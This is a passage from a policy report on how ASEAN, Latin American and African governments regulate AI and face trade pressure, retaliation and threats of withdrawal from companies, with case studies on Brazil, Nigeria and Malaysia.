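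In August 2026, Vietnamese Deputy Prime Minister Lê Tiến Châu called on ASEAN to develop regional principles for the use of AI in the legal and judicial sectors, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026). He wanted ASEAN to develop them by consensus, with respect for each member's sovereignty.

These principles would guide courts and ministries but would not directly bind foreign developers. They could still affect suppliers if several countries put the same requirements into their tenders. A company that wanted to sell a legal research tool to courts in Hanoi, Manila and Jakarta might then build one version that met all three courts' requirements.

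### Latin American declarations

Latin American ministers adopted declarations on AI in Santiago in October 2023 and Montevideo a year later. The declarations express shared aims, and the region does not seem to have common binding rules on AI.

Data protection authorities have come closer to joint enforcement. In May 2023, the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which also includes authorities from Spain and Portugal, announced coordinated action on ChatGPT. Each authority kept its own powers, and no joint order or fine seems to have followed.

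### Would a common market give countries more power?

In the invented example used earlier, each country's market was worth $30 million, defying one country cost the company $10 million on average, and retraining cost $60 million. Suppose eleven such countries sign a regional agreement that requires retraining. The company's best choice depends on who can enforce the agreement.

| Who enforces the rule | Average cost of defying it | Company's best choice |
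|---|---|---|
| Four countries, each separately | $40 million | Defy |
| All eleven countries, each separately | $110 million | Retrain |
| One regulator with a one-in-two chance of shutting the company out of all eleven | $165 million | Retrain |

A regional agreement with eleven signatures therefore has little effect on a company if only four members can enforce it. A common regulator would be much more powerful. In this example, even a one-in-five chance that the regulator would close the whole market would cost the company $66 million on average, which is more than the cost of retraining. But a country with a credible threat of its own gains little from joining others when the required change is cheap, such as adding a filter.

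The African free trade area has more than 1.4 billion consumers, about three times as many as the EU, but they spend much less. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) puts Africa's digital economy at about $180 billion. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company projects $368 billion in 2026 for ASEAN, which has roughly half as many people as Africa's free trade area. The two estimates may not count the same things, but they suggest that ASEAN would have the stronger position if its members acted together.

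Small regulators could also save money by sharing their work. Cai and Guan recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools and that cooperation agreements include clauses against locking buyers in to one supplier. Countries could share the software that sends prompts, the scoring instructions and the statistical methods, but they would still need native speakers for each language. Template contract clauses would be easier to share, and the African protocol would not stop governments from using them, because it does not apply to public procurement.

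But governments may want different things from AI companies. Cai and Guan think most AU members put development first, while Brazil seeks more control over its own technology and rules. They expect countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as cheaper computing power and data in local languages, and doubt that a united bloc will form soon.

An election rule would be especially difficult for ASEAN. Vietnam and Laos are one-party states, Brunei is an absolute monarchy, and Indonesia and the Philippines hold competitive elections. These governments would probably disagree about what a chatbot should say about politicians. They should find it easier to agree on banning sexualised images of children.

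Countries can also act faster alone than through a regional body. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok within a week without a regional agreement, whereas ASEAN would have needed a consensus. But each country then had to negotiate with xAI separately, and none could threaten to keep Grok out of the other two.

### Influence on companies and national laws

No company is publicly known to have changed a model because of a regional strategy or agreement in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America. National laws are more likely to have had this effect, but there is little sign that they have.

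ASEAN's guide closely follows an earlier Singaporean framework, so a single country influenced the region. Châu wanted to base the new principles for courts on the guide, which suggests that it shapes regional discussions. But Vietnam took many of the concepts in its own binding AI law from the EU.

Some African AI strategies and bills predate the AU's strategy, so it cannot have influenced their original versions. Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda all had national AI strategies before 2024. One of the four Nigerian AI bills that passed their second reading together in December 2024 dates from 2023, as does a Kenyan bill to create a professional society that would license work on AI and robotics. Nigerian legislators could still have added ideas from the AU's strategy, but Okolo and Raji found nothing in the 2023 bill on sustainability or inclusive growth, two of the strategy's main concerns. The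 strategy itself shares some wording with the EU AI Act, so an African law that resembles the strategy may instead have been influenced by the Act.

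## Trade pressure, retaliation and withdrawal of service

A regional agreement can raise what a company stands to lose, but some government still has to carry out any threat. Blocking a chatbot or suspending a platform also hurts the state that orders it. Companies know this, so they will believe a threat only if carrying it out would hurt the state less than giving way.

### What a threat costs the state

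In the invented market used earlier, a chatbot company has refused to add a filter, and the government is considering a four-week block. The government values the loss from giving way at $15 million, because the harm would continue and the next company would be encouraged to refuse too. The table gives the costs of the block in millions of dollars, with and without a one-in-ten chance that the company's home government retaliates with tariffs that cost local exporters $100 million.

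| Cost to the state | No risk of tariffs | One-in-ten risk of tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Users and firms lose the tool | 8 | 8 |
| Investors cancel projects | 2 | 2 |
| Regulator and courts handle the case | 1 | 1 |
| Exporters lose sales, on average | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost of the block | 11 | 21 |
| Cost of giving way | 15 | 15 |
| Best choice | Block | Give way |

A greater than 4 percent chance of tariffs is enough to reverse the decision. If the company lowers its estimate of p from one in two to one in twenty in response, even a $2 million filter is no longer worth building. A tariff threat can therefore protect a company without anyone imposing a tariff.

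Most of this harm occurs only if the state's threat fails. If the company adds the filter the day before the block, users lose nothing. Retaliation can also hurt people who gain little from a safer chatbot, such as sugar growers. They could lose a lot from a tariff, so they have good reason to lobby against the block. A judge, unlike a minister, doesn't have to listen to them, which makes a court's threat more believable.

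How much a block harms users depends on how easily they can switch. Indonesians lost standalone Grok for 22 days but could still use every other chatbot. If Brazil blocked ChatGPT for as long, people there would have to send about 4.7 billion messages through other services or not at all. A government that has blocked Grok may therefore be much less willing to block ChatGPT.

Testing a chatbot takes a regulator far less staff time than a legal case. If two people each spent two minutes on every answer in the 1,700-answer comparison described earlier, they would need about 113 hours in total. Five officials working full time on a case as long as Nigeria's 38-month investigation of Meta would use almost 16 years of staff time, and a small office would have to drop other cases to do it.

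### Tariffs and sanctions against Brazil

On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump threatened Brazil with a 50 percent tariff, objecting to the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup and to Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. He ordered the tariff on 30 July. The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had suspended X, and froze any assets he held in the United States.

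The court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway. In November Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from most of the tariff, and in December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs.

By then the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) was preparing tariffs on a firmer legal basis, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR respond to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* explains that, unlike the emergency law, Section 301 requires consultations and public comment first. In Brazil's case the process took a year.

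| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | USTR opens the investigation and asks Brazil for consultations |
| 3 September 2025 | USTR holds a public hearing |
| 15–16 April 2026 | The two governments hold consultations |
| 1 June 2026 | USTR finds against Brazil and proposes a 25 percent tariff |
| 6–7 July 2026 | USTR hears 77 witnesses on the proposal |
| 22 July 2026 | The tariff takes effect on certain goods |
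| 25 November 2026 | USTR proposes further duties on aircraft and sugar |

When it opened the investigation, USTR (2025) cited Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies". A year later, USTR (2026) quoted its head, Jamieson Greer, accusing Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech". Digital trade and electronic payments were only one of the investigation's six subjects. The others were preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, access to the ethanol market and illegal deforestation.

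According to *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, USTR made no finding for the time being on limits to data transfers or on the Brazilian Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling, which made platforms liable for more of what their users post.

The tariff has six grounds, so nobody outside the American government can tell how much of it is a response to digital rules. This also weakens the pressure on Brazil to drop those rules, because the tariff might remain in force over ethanol and deforestation even if it did. USTR can modify or end the tariff later and negotiations can continue (EY, 2026), so Brazil might still obtain relief for a partial concession.

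Tariffs also cost the country that imposes them. The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026) describes the new duties as a partial replacement for the 50 percent tariff, with exceptions including beef, coffee and rare earths. The final list in July also exempted orange juice, energy products and aircraft. American shoppers, factories and airlines buy these goods, and some would be hard to replace.

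The November proposal would remove part of that protection by adding a 10 percent tariff on finished aircraft. Shares in Embraer, Brazil's main aircraft maker, fell about 6 percent in São Paulo (Vargas, 2026, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*). The proposal would also raise duties on some sugar imports above the American quota. USTR has scheduled a hearing for 14 January 2027, so neither duty is in force.

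Brazil's government said the United States was using proposed tariffs to try to make it change its rules on digital commerce, trade preferences and Pix, a popular instant-payment system run by its central bank. It called the proposal unacceptable during negotiations and said it would not yield to such threats, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (Santos, 2026) also names minerals as a suspected motive. Brazil has not ruled out tariffs of its own or a case at the World Trade Organization.

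### The State Department cable

The United States has put quieter pressure on other governments through its diplomats. On 18 February 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a cable telling American diplomats to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates". CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that diplomats were also told to track proposals that would restrict data flows and to promote an international privacy forum that the United States helped found.

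Rubio argued that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI services and help governments censor. The censorship argument is stronger for Vietnam than for a country where an independent authority enforces the rule and courts can review it.

Calixto, an AI governance consultant, argues in *Op-ed* that diplomatic pressure of this kind is already narrowing regulators' choices in Latin America and elsewhere in the Global South. The cable proves that American diplomats had orders to apply such pressure, but not that it worked. No country in the three regions has publicly attributed a change in its AI or data rules to the cable.

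Calixto's example of dependence is more persuasive. Chile's national AI centre built Latam-GPT, an open-source language model, with contributions from 15 Latin American countries, but the model is running on Amazon's cloud until a planned regional supercomputer is ready. A government may hesitate to confront American companies if its alternative to their models also relies on one of them.

### Digital promises in trade agreements

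Trade agreements can turn this kind of pressure into written commitments. The United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia in October 2025 and one with Indonesia in February 2026. It also announced frameworks with several Latin American countries in November 2025. The digital commitments in these deals vary.

| Country | Main digital promise | AI rule it could affect |
|---|---|---|
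| Malaysia | No digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and no duty on American social media and cloud companies to pay into a domestic fund | Levies on foreign AI providers |
| Indonesia | Recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies can move personal data there | Local storage of chatbot conversations |
| Argentina | Recognise American data protection as adequate | Local storage of chatbot conversations |
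| Guatemala | No digital services taxes or other measures that discriminate against American digital services | Rules that cover only the largest foreign chatbots |

None of these promises would clearly prevent the imaginary election law, which applies to every chatbot, wherever it comes from. An American company could still complain if the law covered only services with millions of users and all of those services were American. Malaysia's eight-million-user licensing threshold is easier to defend because it also applies to TikTok, WeChat and Telegram.

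The legal status of the agreements is uncertain. The Supreme Court's February ruling did not cancel them, because it concerned the president's powers under American law. But it removed the emergency tariffs, which the partners had sought to lower by making their promises. It is unclear which of the agreements have since entered into force.

The partners may keep their promises anyway, because the Section 301 tariffs on Brazil gave other governments good reason to think that Washington could replace a lost tariff within months if it had an investigation ready. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the action the first major Section 301 tariff on a single country since the ruling.

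Southeast Asian governments have nevertheless acted against an American AI product. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing its agreement. Indonesia blocked it in January 2026 and signed its own agreement the following month. The United States is not publicly known to have taken any trade measure against either country over the blocks.

The subject of the dispute probably explains much of the difference from Brazil. American officials would find it hard to defend sexualised images of children, and 35 state attorneys general were demanding changes from xAI at the time. Brazil's orders against X concerned political accounts, which the Trump administration regards as a matter of free speech. A rule on what chatbots may say about election candidates would be closer to the Brazilian orders, and so more likely to provoke retaliation than a rule on sexual images.

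### Pressure from China

No comparable Chinese tariff or sanction over AI rules in these regions is publicly known. In the February cable, Rubio accused China of "bundling enticing technology infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies" but gave little further detail, according to CP24. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the cable.

China objects when other governments restrict its technology. After Australia and South Korea limited official use of DeepSeek in February 2025, China's foreign ministry accused governments of politicising trade and technology. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry told Malaysia it had serious concerns about parts of Malaysia's agreement with the United States. Neither complaint was about a rule on a chatbot's answers.

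Chinese companies may also have less to lose, since many of their models are open-weight. The Chinese government could still respond through loans, construction projects or purchases of minerals and food. Such pressure would be harder to detect than an American tariff because it would not require a published investigation.

### Companies that threaten to leave

In 2025 Meta said in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. It faced fines of about $290 million from the consumer and data protection commissions and the advertising regulator, including $37.5 million from the latter. The warning did not mention WhatsApp, although WhatsApp's handling of data was central to the largest fine.

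The consumer commission called the warning a tactic to win public sympathy and said that leaving would not cancel what Meta owed. Meta stayed in Nigeria. Its main complaint had been about the other commission's demand that it get approval before moving personal data out of the country. That commission gave up its whole fine in the November settlement.

The timing is consistent with Meta's threat having worked, but it is only weak evidence that it did. The data protection commission may also have feared losing in court, and the settlement papers do not show that the threat changed its mind. By leaving, Meta would have given up its business with tens of millions of Nigerians to escape fines it was still contesting, so officials had reason to doubt that it would go.

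Companies more often withdraw only the feature a rule covers. In 2024 Brazil's electoral court required platforms that sold political advertising to keep a public library of it. Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil that May but kept the rest of its business there. Meta paused its AI assistant during its dispute with the data protection authority. Threats of partial withdrawal are more believable than threats to leave the country, because carrying them out costs the company much less.

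X also withdrew only partially from Brazil in 2024, closing its office there but continuing to serve Brazilians from abroad until the court blocked it.

The dispute over Anthropic's export controls showed that the American government can cut off foreign users from a model even if its developer wants to keep serving them. A hospital or ministry that relies on one hosted model would suffer whether the developer or the government withdrew it. Running an open-weight model on local machines protects against this, provided the user can manage without the developer's updates.

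### The fight over Brazil's digital markets bill

Brazil's bill to give its competition authority new powers over large technology companies has become the clearest test of whether pressure decides the outcome. *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?* (Fleck and Martins, 2026) reports that Google paid a think tank to study the effects of the European law that inspired the bill. An industry group with technology executives on its board also paid for articles in the Brazilian press that raised concerns about costs to consumers.

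The most common argument against Brazil's digital markets bill is that it will drive away investment and slow innovation. Kolios, of the US Chamber of Commerce, makes a related argument in *Brazil's Digital Markets Bill* (2026), citing compliance burdens, stalled innovation and unhappy consumers in Europe. João Brant, the Brazilian government's secretary for digital policy, replies that the bill removes barriers that large platforms impose on other companies, and that more competition encourages innovation. A policy manager at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agrees with him.

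Both sides have an interest in the answer. Mozilla competes with Google and Apple, and the Chamber represents large American companies. Direct evidence about AI investment is scarce, but OpenAI opened its commercial operations in São Paulo in August 2026, while the bill was pending and after the electoral court had restricted chatbots. Regulation had evidently not made Brazil unattractive to OpenAI, though other companies may have invested less because of it.

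In early August, Silva (2026) reported in *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* that the government had paused the bill because of American tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and lobbying. *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers*, which Silva published the same morning, instead describes the bill as narrowed and its vote as delayed.

Later events support the second account. By the end of October the government wanted Congress to pass the bill by December, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Pushes Big Tech Rules Before Year-End* (2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just won re-election and promised in his victory speech to regulate large technology companies. The August pause may therefore have had as much to do with the election as with Washington, since Brazil's Congress usually votes on little during a campaign.

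Deputies postponed a vote on the bill planned for 17 November. Eight days later, USTR proposed its duties on aircraft, a threat aimed at one of Brazil's best-known companies. The lower house still passed the bill on 3 December.

Pressure may still have weakened the bill. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's Big Tech bill clears the House, minus some teeth* (2026) describes the approved version as slower, narrower and harder to trigger. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a company can be designated only if it has high revenue and every characteristic on a list that includes substantial market power and control over important data.

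Nobody has shown whether these limits came from American threats, company lobbying or ordinary bargaining among deputies. The largest American companies are still covered, since all five that the lower house names have revenues far above the threshold of R$50 billion (about $8.8 billion).

Brazilian politics may now be a bigger obstacle to the bill than American tariffs. The Senate still has to vote, and a new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Liberal Party, which has opposed technology regulation, will be the largest party in both houses, with 121 of 513 deputies and 28 of 81 senators. If the bill fails in the new Congress, American officials may claim credit, even though the Brazilian election had already made that result likely.

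### Documented retreats and supposed ones

Showing that a government retreated under trade pressure requires evidence that the threat caused the change, not just that it came first. Canada is a clear example. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax so that talks could resume. Few cases in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America have such direct evidence.

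| Case | What the government did | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's possible levy on platforms and cloud companies | Promised not to impose it on American ones | Strong, because the promise is in the trade agreement |
| Nigeria's $32.8 million fine on Meta | Gave it up in a settlement | Weak, because the commission may have feared losing in court |
| Indonesia's appointment of OpenAI to collect value-added tax | Removed OpenAI from the list | None public, because officials gave no reason |
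| Brazil's digital markets bill | Delayed it, narrowed it and passed it in the lower house | Mixed for the delay and unclear for the narrowing |
| Brazil's prosecution of Bolsonaro | Continued to a conviction | Pressure failed |

The table probably understates the influence of threats. It can't count cases where a ministry quietly decides not to draft a rule, and small countries that depend on American trade have the most reason to avoid drafting one. But the table may also overstate that influence in some cases, because officials can blame Washington when they abandon a rule that they lacked the staff or the votes to pass.

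Brazil is a poor guide to what Kenya or Cambodia could withstand, because it has a large domestic market, other buyers for many of its exports and courts that can act without the government's approval. A smaller country may do better with measures that give a foreign government less to object to, such as requiring its own hospitals to test a chatbot before they buy it.
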